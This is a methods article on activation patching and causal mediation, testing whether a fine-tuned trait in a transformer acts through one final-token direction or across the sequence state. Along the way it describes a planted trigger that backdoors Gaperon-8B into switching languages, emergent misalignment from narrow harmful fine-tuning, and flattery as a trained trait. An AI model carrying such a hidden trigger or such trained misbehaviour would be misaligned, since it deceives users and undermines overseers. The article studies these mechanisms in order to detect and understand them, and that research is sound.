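# Does a learned trait sit at the final token or across the sequence? Testing mediation in transformers with state swaps and activation patches

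## What is being tested, and the parts of a transformer involved

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a comparatively small set of examples. It can give the model a lasting tendency that the original lacked, such as a particular tone or a habit of flattering the user. Here, a *trait* is any measurable tendency of this kind, whether it comes from training or from an instruction in the prompt. Researchers mainly use activation patching to find where in the network a trait acts. They run a model, replace some of its internal values with values from another run, and measure how the output changes.

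For example, in *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 English instructions paired with machine-translated German answers. Given a new English instruction, the fine-tuned model, or *trait model*, answers in German. The *control model* is the original, which has the same architecture and answers in English.

Both models receive the same English question, so the German must come from something that training changed. One hypothesis is that the trait model writes a particular vector, the *final-token direction*, into its internal state while processing the last prompt token, and that this vector turns the answer German. The other is that training changed how the model processes many of the prompt's tokens, and that the German answer depends on all those altered states together. This matters in practice because anyone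 who tries to detect or remove a trait using one vector at one position assumes the first hypothesis.

### How a decoder produces the next token

Chat models are decoders, transformers that generate text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that lets non-experts try activation patching. A chat model's prompt also contains template tokens, fixed markers that separate the system message, the user's turn and the answer. The last prompt token is therefore usually a marker rather than a word the user typed.

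The model keeps one vector for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Write $h_p$ for the vector at position $p$ on entry to some layer, and $\bar h_p$ for the same vector after rescaling to a standard size. Each layer first applies attention, the only step that carries information from one position to another. Following the equations in Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value with three learned matrices:

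$$q_p = R_p W_q \bar h_p, \qquad k_j = R_j W_k \bar h_j, \qquad v_j = W_v \bar h_j$$

Here $R_p$ is a rotation that encodes the position. The match between the query at position $p$ and the key at position $j$ sets how much of the value at $j$ flows to $p$:

$$a_{pj} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le p}\exp(q_p \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_p = \sum_{j \le p} a_{pj}\, v_j$$

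where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The condition $j \le p$ is the *causal mask*: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. The layer has many such heads and adds their combined output to $h_p$. A small feed-forward network then processes each position on its own and adds its output as well. Because every layer adds to the vector and none replaces it, researchers call the running total the *residual stream*.

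After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, the model picks a token using only the prediction at the last position, appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process.

Because of the causal mask, later tokens cannot alter what the model computed at earlier ones. The keys and values of past tokens therefore never change, and the software stores them in the *KV cache* instead of recomputing them at each step. The residual stream determines everything in the cache. Qasim and colleagues ran six models both with the cache and with every key and value recomputed from scratch, and obtained identical text over 30 tokens. They note an exception for layers with sliding-window attention, in which each token can draw only on a recent stretch of text. In those layers, the key also depends on the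 token's place within the window, though the value remains exactly recoverable.

That identity holds within a single model. Fine-tuning can change $W_k$ and $W_v$, as it did for Loos and Eberle, and then the same residual vector yields different keys and values in the trait model and the control model, so copying the trait model's cache is a different intervention from copying its residual stream. A few newer architectures also don't keep keys and values for each token in every layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of Loos and Eberle's three models, 24 of the 32 attention layers keep only a summary of fixed size. The broader term *sequence state* means the internal states of all positions processed so far, at all layers, in whatever form the architecture keeps them.

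### Why the last token is the obvious candidate

Of the prompt tokens, only the last can attend to the entire prompt, and the model predicts the first token of the answer from that position. A trait that depends on the whole question would therefore seem to have to pass through it.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines one such case in Gaperon-8B. During pre-training, the model's makers planted a trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that switches the output from English to French. The switch is a response to something in the prompt, not a standing trait from fine-tuning. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger into the last position. Overwriting that position, at any layer tested, with its state from a run without the trigger removed the preference for French. The overwrite removed about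 95 per cent of the effect when ordinary English words replaced the trigger, and more than 100 per cent when random noise did, which suggests that the noise pushed the model away from French.

The result is less general than it looks, for two reasons. The last position held the final token of the trigger, so overwriting it in the early layers damages the trigger as well as any information the model has gathered from it. And the measure was the model's preference between French and English for the next token, which is always computed from the last position.

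At the top layer, the next-token probabilities depend only on the last position's vector, so every trait trivially passes through the final token. The final-token hypothesis is informative only if it is narrower: that the trait is already present at the final token in a lower layer, that a single direction, rather than the full vector, carries it, and that it governs the whole answer.

The argument from the causal mask does not extend to the whole answer. The second reply token is predicted at the position of the first, which can attend directly to every prompt token. In a reply of 200 tokens, 199 come from positions other than the last prompt token. A vector at the last prompt token can still influence them, because its keys and values stay in the cache and because a first word in German makes a second German word likely. But every earlier prompt token can also influence them through the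 cache.

Loos and Eberle tested this by giving the control model the trait model's cache for every prompt token except the last. The control model then processed the last token and wrote the reply with its own weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, between 78 and 97 per cent of the replies were German, depending on the learning rate. So the trait model's computation at the last prompt token was mostly unnecessary for producing German replies.

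Even so, the final token may have a role here, since the control model may have collected the altered earlier states into its own last token and acted from there. Adding the last prompt token to the copied cache considerably increased the effect in cases of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice (on medicine, for example) starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Traits from the same laboratory and the same training recipe can thus differ in how much they depend on one position.

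The answer can also change with depth. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions by swapping internal states on prompts built around textbook summaries. It reports that below layer 12 the difference between the versions was spread over the sequence, and that in one comparison the instruction tokens before the text alone carried 34 to 48 per cent of it. From layer 14 onward, the positions after the text carried the difference. A researcher who patched only at layer 20 would find the difference near the end of the prompt and could easily miss where it began.

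### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis makes this question precise. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which is called a *mediator*.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, with single neurons and attention heads as mediators. They used the prompt "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio from 0.14 to 13.1. To measure how much of the effect passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes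 for "man". They changed the input rather than training a trait into the models for the experiment.

For a trained trait, the change lies in the weights and the prompt stays the same. Let 1 stand for the trait model and 0 for the control model. Let $M$ be the internal state under test, and let $Y(a, M(b))$ be the trait score when model $a$ runs with $M$ held at the value it has in model $b$. With Pearl's definitions:

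$$\text{Total effect} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

The indirect effect is how much of the trait the control model gains when it receives the trait model's state. The direct effect is how much of the trait remains when the trait model runs with the control model's state. These quantities are hard to estimate in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. An experimenter can run a language model on the same prompt repeatedly, and so can measure each quantity.

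In a transformer, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that they do in linear systems, but a transformer is not linear. In the German example, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the control model with the trait model's cache answered in German at least 78 per cent of the time, and the trait model with the control model's cache did so 64 per cent of the time. If the control model by itself never answers in German, the two effects add up to at least 142 points, out of a possible total of 100. The sum is too large because either the trait model's cache or its weights alone can produce German answers most of the time, so the overlap is counted twice.

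Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the discrepancy the interaction:

$$\text{Interaction} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0))$$

It is negative when either route is enough on its own, as with the German model, and positive when the trait needs both routes at once. They prove that its size depends on how far the intervention moves the mediator and everything that bypasses it, and on how strongly the later layers curve. This would explain why Vig and colleagues, whose test sentences differed by a single pronoun, found that their effects nearly added up. When the compared inputs differ more, the choice of measure matters a great deal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much restoring them adds, then by how much corrupting them removes. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a test of subject–verb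 agreement, but 0.15 on a name-completion task in GPT-2 medium.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues reserve "natural indirect effect" for the loss on removal, $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))$, and call Pearl's version the "pure" indirect effect. Both conventions are legitimate. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out the two ways of splitting the total effect, and each is exact as long as both terms come from the same split.

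### Decodable, sufficient, relied upon

"The trait is in this state" can mean three things, and studies often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that the trait is *decodable*. This means that a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal vectors, can tell from the state whether the trait is present. As Vig and colleagues point out, this is a correlation, so the model may not use the information the probe detects. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B had to track a changing situation described in its prompt (again, not a trained trait). Patching in the directions that best decoded the situation at the final token recovered almost none of the effect, while directions computed by subtracting one average from another decoded slightly worse but recovered most or all of it.

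Probes can also miss a state that matters, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the state is unimportant. In the study of the Latin trigger, probes classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, but overwriting the last position at those layers eliminated the French output. Kulumba and colleagues had trained their probes on 30 pairs of ordinary French and English sentences, so a probe trained on triggered text might have done better.

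A state is *sufficient* when putting it into the control model produces the trait, meaning the indirect effect is close to the total effect. The trait model *relies on* the state when replacing it with the control model's version removes the trait, meaning the direct effect is close to zero. Neither implies the other, and Loos and Eberle found traits in all four combinations. With their standard training settings, the cache was sufficient for German replies and the trait model also relied on it. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to reason step by step even when told not to, had a sufficient cache that it did not rely on. For misalignment on Qwen2.5-7B, the model relied on the cache without the last prompt token, but that cache was not sufficient. For extracting records in JSON, a structured data format, it was neither sufficient nor relied on.

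These labels depend on the training run as much as on the kind of trait. When the learning rate was twenty times higher, the German cache was still sufficient, but the trait model still gave 86 per cent of its replies in German when it had to use the control model's cache. Testing only whether the German cache was sufficient would have missed this change.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Four procedures help distinguish between the hypotheses. The first tests a single direction at the final token. The second, a *state swap*, replaces the recipient's states with the exact states from another run. The third independently varies the source of the state and the source of the *suffix* (the remaining tokens and the weights that process them). The fourth adds a difference vector at every token.

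| Test | If a final-token direction carries the trait | If the sequence state carries the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction at the final token | Adding it gives the control model most of the trait; removing it takes most of the trait from the trait model | Adding or removing it changes little |
| State swap | The last token's state moves about as much of the trait as all tokens' states together | The last token's state moves little; all tokens' states together move most of it |
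| State crossed with suffix, cut just before the last prompt token | The score follows the suffix | The score follows the state |
| Difference added at every token | Little gain over adding it at the last token alone | A clear gain over the last token alone |

The third row assumes that the trait model's own weights create the direction at the last token. If attention instead builds it there from altered earlier states, as happened with the Latin trigger, the score will follow the state under both hypotheses. The experimenter then has to hold the last token at its control value while swapping the earlier ones. In the last row, a gain from adding a difference at every token supports the sequence-state hypothesis, but a failure is only weak evidence against it, because a single vector only roughly approximates states that vary from token to token.

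Some trained behaviours are carried neither by the final token's state nor by the states across the prompt. When Loos and Eberle gave the control model the trait model's cache for the JSON task, it extracted none of the records correctly, even when the cache came from a version trained at ten times the usual learning rate. For this task, the trained behaviour depended mostly on the weights used while the model writes its answer, and no state taken from the prompt could reproduce it.

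## Preparing the comparison and choosing the measure

All four procedures compare the control run's score, the trait run's score, and the score after a patch. Before the first patch, the experimenter chooses which two runs to compare, how to align their tokens, and what to count as the trait. The meaning of the scores depends on these choices.

### Choosing the two runs

For a trained trait, the obvious comparison is between the trait model and a control model run on identical text, which also keeps the tokens of the two runs aligned.

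Fine-tuning changes more than the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B-Base with 24 fine-tuned versions, each trained for a different trait, by averaging the shift in activations over 50 neutral prompts. At layer 31, about half the length of each shift lay along one axis that all 24 shared. Largely because of this axis, even traits with opposite effects on behaviour shifted the activations in positively correlated directions. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) similarly reports that LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small add-on matrices, leaves a detectable mark on the activations whatever the training data.

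A control model with matched training removes much of this. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for emergent misalignment from thirteen fine-tuning datasets. For twelve of them, they also trained a benign control with the same prompts, settings and random seed, but with aligned answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general explains the effect.

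How much a poor match matters depends on the trait. Loos and Eberle used the original model as their control, and a poor match probably matters little there because general drift from fine-tuning is unlikely to make a model answer in German. It matters more for a vaguer trait, such as warmth, because drift alone could change the score. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that the match may matter less for detection. Its automated agents, which worked from activation differences, did about as well when the comparison model had not had chat training as when it had. But a state swap copies the whole state, including whatever chat training added, so the experimenter cannot tell which part produced the effect.

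The alternative is to run one model twice, once with a trait prompt and once with a neutral prompt. The weights are then identical, but the input text differs, and the result applies to a prompted trait, which may not resemble a trained one.

### Aligning the tokens

If the trait prompt is three tokens longer than the neutral one, every word after it is three positions later. Patching by position number then replaces one word's state with another's, and cached keys are also rotated for the wrong position.

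One solution is to make the prompts equally long. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify either the correct option in a multiple-choice question or the incorrect ones. They padded the two instructions to the same number of tokens and ended each prompt with a new, untrained token, whose state they swapped in both directions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing key words with similar ones of equal token length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". For texts of unequal length, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, copies states only up to the length of the shorter text. This works when the texts share a beginning and differ at the end, but not when the difference comes first, as it does with a system prompt.

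Even when the prompts have equal length, swapping states at positions where the words differ can amount to rewriting the words. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a design abandoned for this reason. It used an in-context task, with no trained trait. The prompt told a story in which objects changed places, and the edit swapped in states from a different story. All 144 objects that should have moved did, but when asked what the edited line had said, the model gave the other story's version all 48 times. For a prompted trait, it is therefore safer to swap states only at positions after the instruction, where both runs contain the same words.

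### Three ways to score the trait

The *log-odds margin* compares two possible next tokens, $a$, typical of the trait, and $b$, typical of the control:

$$m = \log p(a) - \log p(b)$$

For German replies, $a$ might be "Die" and $b$ "The". The margin is the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. It also shows changes that are hard to see in probabilities. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that moving a token from 99 to 99.9999 per cent requires raising its logit by 9.22, though its probability rises by less than one percentage point. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises computing several measures and favours the logit difference when they disagree. Zhang and Nanda found such a disagreement when they searched GPT-2 small for attention heads involved in a name-completion task. With equal-length replacements,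 the logit difference identified both heads known to work against the correct name, while probability identified only one.

The margin requires a pair of tokens that represents the trait. Such pairs exist for languages, but there is no obvious one for flattery. The margin also covers only one position, and it can change a lot without changing the answer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) notes this for some patches on a number-comparison task.

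The *distance between output distributions* needs no chosen tokens. The usual version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D(P_{\text{trait}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_v P_{\text{trait}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{trait}}(v)}{P(v)}$$

The effect of a patch is how much it reduces this distance, starting from the control's distribution. But this measure counts every difference, so a patch can score well by restoring the trait model's punctuation, and if the control is badly matched, much of the distance may have nothing to do with the trait.

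The third measure is the *rate of the trait in sampled text*. It comes closest to what people mean by a trait, but it depends on the most choices. Domingues and colleagues generated ten replies to each open-ended prompt and used two other language models as judges to score each reply from 0 to 100 for behaviour and coherence. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for behaviour and above 50 for coherence. A different judge or threshold would change the rate, and a patch that moves replies from 80 to 40 for behaviour leaves the rate unchanged.

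The margin is well suited to finding where an effect lies, because it takes little compute and is sensitive to small changes. The sampled rate can then confirm that the effect changes what the model writes.

### The recovered share

To compare patches, researchers usually rescale the score so that the control is 0 and the trait is 1. The *recovered share* is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{trait}} - S_{\text{control}}}$$

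When the trait state goes into the control model, $R$ is Pearl's indirect effect divided by the total effect, a ratio that medical statisticians call the proportion mediated. The same formula gives the share of the trait that remains when the control state goes into the trait model.

Suppose the margin between "Die" and "The" is −2 in the control model, 3 in the trait model and 1.5 after a patch. The recovered share is then $R = (1.5 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.70$. If these two tokens take all the probability, "Die" has a probability of 0.12 in the control model, 0.95 in the trait model and 0.82 after the patch, which gives a recovered share of 0.84. The same patch and outputs give different shares under the two measures, so a recovered share means little unless the author says which measure it uses.

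The formula becomes unreliable when the trait and control scores are close. Suppose the trait model flatters the user in 12 per cent of replies and the control model in 10 per cent. A patched rate of 15 per cent then gives a recovered share of 250 per cent, and a rate of 9 per cent gives −50 per cent. With 200 independent replies per condition, the standard error of each rate is about 2 percentage points, as large as the gap between the two models.

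*Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* estimated a total effect of −0.0019 on one liver enzyme and an indirect effect of −0.0033. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives 174 per cent. The published ratio, which summarises ratios computed separately for each draw from the statistical model, was 38.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −65.6 to 77.1.

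Averaging over prompts makes this worse, because one prompt with a tiny gap can dominate the average. Suppose one prompt has a gap of 5 and a gain of 3.5, and another has a gap of 0.1 and a gain of 0.6. The average of the two shares is 3.35, but the total gain divided by the total gap is 0.80. *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* faced the same instability and divided the average indirect effect by the average total effect. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) dropped pairs with small gaps, which left 229 of 256 pairs on one task. Dropping pairs is reasonable if researchers set the cut-off in advance, though the result then holds only for prompts with a clear contrast.

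*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids dividing by a small gap by counting how often the patched model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. For weak effects, *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* suggests simply reporting the indirect effect with its confidence interval. Any recovered share should appear alongside the raw trait, control and patched scores.

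### When one changed word carries the trait

The trait's rate in sampled text is also harder to interpret because each word the model generates depends on the words before it. If a patch changes one early word, the trait can persist in later text because of that word, even if the altered internal state has no further effect.

In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They added a vector that makes the model's responses to harmful requests safer, rather than training a trait into it. They added the vector once, at layer 20 of the third reasoning token. The reasoning usually opens with "Okay, so I". In 94 per cent of the 272 pairs of runs checked, the edit changed the next token, always from "I" to "the".

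The experiment compared four conditions to separate the effect of the word from that of the state. Each condition was run on 273 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and 450 derived from SORRY-Bench, with three random seeds, for 8,676 outputs in all. In every condition, the model wrote freely after the token that followed the edit. The scores are percentage-point gains in the share of outputs for which a judge model rated both the reasoning and the answer safe.

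| Condition | Internal state | Next token | Gain, StrongREJECT | Gain, SORRY-Bench set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Original | Model's own | 0 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) |
| Full steering | Edited | Model's own | +50.67 | +27.33 |
| Token-only | Original | Taken from the full-steering run | +49.57 | +26.81 |
| State-only | Edited | Taken from the unedited run | −0.24 | +0.74 |

Replacing one word without editing the state reproduced about 98 per cent of the net gain. Editing the state while holding that word fixed produced almost no gain.

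This matters for the final-token hypothesis because a vector at the last prompt token could change the first word from "The" to "Die" and have no further influence, yet the whole reply might still come out in German and the recovered share approach 1. Running the same four conditions with a patch instead of the steering vector would show whether this happens.

Zhang and colleagues tested only one position at one layer of one model, so their result doesn't show that the effect always comes from the words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found an effect of the state with every word held fixed. They had models write twelve short passages about two invented "zones", then processed the same text again while adding a vector for positive or negative feeling at the tokens about one zone. They then removed the vector, asked which zone the model would continue in,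 and measured the log-odds margin between the names. In OLMo-2-32B, the margin rose steadily with the strength of the vector, and the effect was robust in five of the seven models. This study also used steering rather than a trained trait. Zhang and colleagues intervened on one token, while Berg and Kaiser intervened across six turns of conversation, which may explain part of the difference in results.

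The rate at which a trait appears in freely sampled text includes the influence of changed words, so an experimenter who reports only this rate cannot say whether the trait came through those words or directly through the model's internal state. Measuring a margin on fixed text excludes the influence of changed words.

### Controls for the patch itself

A *self-swap* replaces a state with an identical copy from the same run. The output should not change, and if it does, the patching code has a bug. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) ran this check on its models, and two of them, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, failed. Their patching results were weak or unstable, and without the check, a reader might have mistaken a software problem for a finding about the models.

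A state from an *unrelated source*, such as the control model's state on a different prompt of equal length, shows how much any foreign but realistic state disturbs the recipient. The trait model's state on a different prompt tests something else, because it may well transfer a general trait such as tone along with the wrong content.

A *norm-matched random vector* has the same length as the real state or difference but a random direction. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, show why it is necessary. They took states from step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems and put them into the final position of runs that asked for the answer alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least one such patch produced the correct answer for 99.5 per cent of problems. But they tried every solution token at about half the layers, so each problem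 had many chances to succeed. When they replaced the states behind the successful patches with random vectors, 20.7 per cent still gave the correct answer, so in those cases disturbing the final position was enough.

Random vectors are a weak control because they don't represent anything meaningful in the model. Berg and Kaiser also tried vectors for indoor against outdoor, large against small, and fast against slow, all the same length as their feeling vector. Some of these moved the choice in the same direction whether added or subtracted, which suggests that the model was avoiding the disturbed zone regardless of what the vector represented. Reversing the sign of a real trait direction should reverse its effect.

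The *coherence check* tests whether the patched model still writes sensible text, and how the experimenter treats nonsense can change the result. Suppose 60 of 100 patched replies are gibberish and 20 of the other 40 show the trait. The trait rate is 50 per cent if the experimenter drops the gibberish, as Domingues and colleagues do, and 20 per cent if the experimenter keeps it in the denominator, as Zhang and colleagues do with malformed outputs. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter also reports the share of incoherent replies.

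### Prompts, completions and training runs

Completions of the same prompt are correlated, so they are not independent observations. If a question invites flattery, for example, most of its completions will contain flattery. With $k$ completions per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the variance of the average is $1 + (k-1)\rho$ times what it would be if all completions were independent. At $k = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$ the factor is 5.5, so an average over 1,000 completions of 100 prompts is about as precise as one over 182 independent completions.

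The remedy is a clustered bootstrap, in which the experimenter repeatedly draws a set of prompts at random, with replacement, keeps all the completions of each, and recomputes the result. The spread of the results gives the interval. If every condition uses the same prompts, the experimenter first takes the difference within each prompt. Zhang and colleagues used this paired method to compare two versions of their steering vector at half strength on StrongREJECT, and found a difference of 43.47 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 39.07 to 47.86. Gao and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, to remove sampling noise. But this gives only one reply per prompt, which may not be typical of the model's replies.

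None of this covers variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate steering vector for the fourth reasoning token. At the standard strength, it changed the StrongREJECT safety rate by −2.32 points, with a standard deviation of 2.38 across three generation seeds, so it appeared to have no effect. They then trained the vector three more times from different seeds, and the gains were 28.57, −0.49 and 6.35 points. Three retrained vectors for the third token all gained between 48.7 and 49.6 points. Testing the original fourth-token vector on more prompts or completions could not have revealed this instability between training runs.

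Those repeated runs trained a vector with the model's weights frozen, but the same reasoning applies to a fine-tuned model. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their models once. Giving the control the same seed removes one source of difference within each pair, but it doesn't show whether a second pair would behave the same way. For a claim about what a training procedure does to a model, each independently trained pair of trait and control models counts as one sample, and collecting more replies from the same pair doesn't increase the sample size.

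## Testing a single direction at the final token

Under the final-token hypothesis, the trait acts through one position and, within that position, through one direction. Either part of this hypothesis can be true without the other. Fine-tuning might add the same vector at every prompt token, or it might change the last token's state in many directions. A useful test is therefore to edit the proposed direction, then replace the whole state at the last prompt token, and compare the results.

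### Estimating, adding and removing a direction

The experimenter runs the trait model and the control model on the same $N$ prompts and records the residual vector at the last prompt token at some layer, $h_i^{T}$ and $h_i^{C}$. The direction is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{T} - h_i^{C}\right), \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The prompts used to estimate the vector must not reappear in the later test, or the vector may succeed because it contains details of those prompts. A shift estimated on one set of prompts usually carries over to others, at least in part. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found moderately to highly similar shifts on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts.

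Comparing estimates of the direction from two separate halves of the data shows whether there is enough data to estimate it reliably. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a behaviour it calls derailing. The two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Directions from ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, separated the test items equally well on average, but the estimates from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. A direction can therefore classify well even when the data are not enough to estimate it reliably.

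To add the direction, the experimenter changes the control model's vector at the last prompt token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \hat v$$

The strength $\alpha$ matters a great deal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) scales it by the average length of the residual vector at the last prompt token, which makes strengths comparable between layers. For a question about mediation, though, the natural choice is the value that the trait model itself has on the same prompt:

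$$h^{C} \leftarrow h^{C} + \left[(h^{T} - h^{C})\cdot \hat v\right]\hat v$$

This is the same as setting $\alpha = \|v\|$ on average over the estimation prompts. A much larger $\alpha$ pushes the control model to values that the trait model rarely or never reaches.

To remove the direction from the trait model, the usual formula subtracts the vector's projection:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

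Projecting out $\hat v$ sets the component along it to zero, which need not be its value in the control model. Suppose the component averages 12 in the trait model and 8 in the control model. Fine-tuning accounts for 4, but the projection removes all 12, so the trait may disappear because the model has lost the 8 that the control model also has. Replacing the trait model's component with the control model's avoids this problem.

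A removal test also needs a random direction as a control. When *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed a random direction at every layer, 42 of 50 completions changed in one split of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the derailing persisted. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most of the derailing, leaving 9 derailed completions in one split and 5 in the other.

### Replacing the whole state

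The next step is to copy the trait model's entire vector at the last prompt token into the control model at the same layer. The control model then runs its remaining layers with its own weights, and the last token still attends to the control model's earlier tokens.

Swapping in the trait model's full final-token state copies its value along every direction at once, including any that the experimenter failed to find. If the trait still doesn't appear in the control model, no direction at that position and layer carries enough of the trait to produce it, so a better estimate of $v$ would not have helped.

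There is one exception in principle. Part of the trait model's state might suppress the trait, so that copying a single direction works where copying the whole vector fails. But the trait model always has both parts together, so such a success would not explain how it normally produces the trait. (Edits along one direction can also work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use, a problem that belongs with the interpretation of mixed results.)

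A patch that fails at one layer may still work at another, so the experimenter repeats the replacement at every layer. At layer 5, information about the trait may not yet have moved from earlier tokens to the last one. A patch at layer 15 can't change the keys and values already cached for the last token at lower layers. If replacing the whole state works but replacing only its component along the proposed direction doesn't, the trait can pass through that position but depends on more than that direction.

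Replacing the whole state can transmit a lot of information. In the arithmetic experiments of Mehrafarin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B solved 8.7 per cent of problems without a patch, while single patches from the middle layers succeeded 31.4 per cent of the time. The second figure is an average over patches, so it doesn't depend on how many they tried. A whole-state replacement is therefore unlikely to fail because one position can never hold enough information.

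### Why success in the last layers locates nothing

Let $h_L$ be the vector at the last prompt token after the top layer, and $W_U$ the output matrix. The model computes its next-token probabilities as

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)\big)$$

where "norm" is the final rescaling. Nothing else enters this formula. If the experimenter replaces $h_L^{C}$ with $h_L^{T}$, and both models share the output matrix and the rescaling, then

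$$p_{\text{patched}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L^{T})\big) = p_{T}$$

If both runs use the same output matrix, the patched model has exactly the trait model's next-token probabilities, so the recovered share is 1 for any measure of that token. This holds for every trait and prompt, wherever the trait originated. A prompted trait always meets this condition because both runs use the same model. If fine-tuning changed the output matrix, the match is only approximate.

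Layers just below the top are almost as uninformative. Let $u_m$ be what layer $m$ adds to the last token's vector. Then

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} u_m$$

A patch at layer $\ell$ sets $h_\ell$ to the trait model's value, so only the additions from later layers can differ. Later patches leave fewer of these additions, and the recovered share must reach 1 by the final layer. A rise over the last few layers is therefore not evidence of where the trait came from. A successful patch is informative when it is made well before the final layer, at a layer where patching in a state from an unrelated source fails.

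Later tokens cannot attend to the top layer's state $h_L$, because no later layer computes keys and values from it. A patch there therefore affects the rest of the reply only through the first word, as the steering vector did in the REACT experiment.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested factual recall rather than a learned trait. It used pairs of prompts that asked for the same fact in different ways, one of which succeeded and the other failed. Copying the outputs of all the late layers at the last position from the successful run into the failing one recovered the answer in 64.7 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. But this did not consistently do better than copying a random set of components from all depths. Copying only the late feed-forward outputs gave clearer evidence, recovering the answer in 50 to 90 per cent of pairs, against at most 9.7 per cent when the outputs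 came from a question about a different fact.

The layer where a difference is easiest to see can be the wrong place to intervene. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared layers at four depths in two small models fine-tuned on synthetic documents. The activation differences between the fine-tuned and original models were easiest to translate into relevant words at the last layer, but steering with them worked best in the middle of the network and got worse in later layers.

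### Single directions for trained traits

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified a residual-stream direction that influences whether a model refuses a request. Researchers have since looked for similar directions behind trained traits. These studies differ in which tokens they use to estimate the direction and which they edit. A result is evidence about the final-token hypothesis only if the study edits just the last token.

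The best case for the hypothesis comes from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in invented scenarios, without labelling which was which. They then tested whether the model could identify its own attitude to risk. A LoRA adapter on the feed-forward block of layer 22 alone did as well as adapters on all layers. The vectors this adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, lay almost along a single line.

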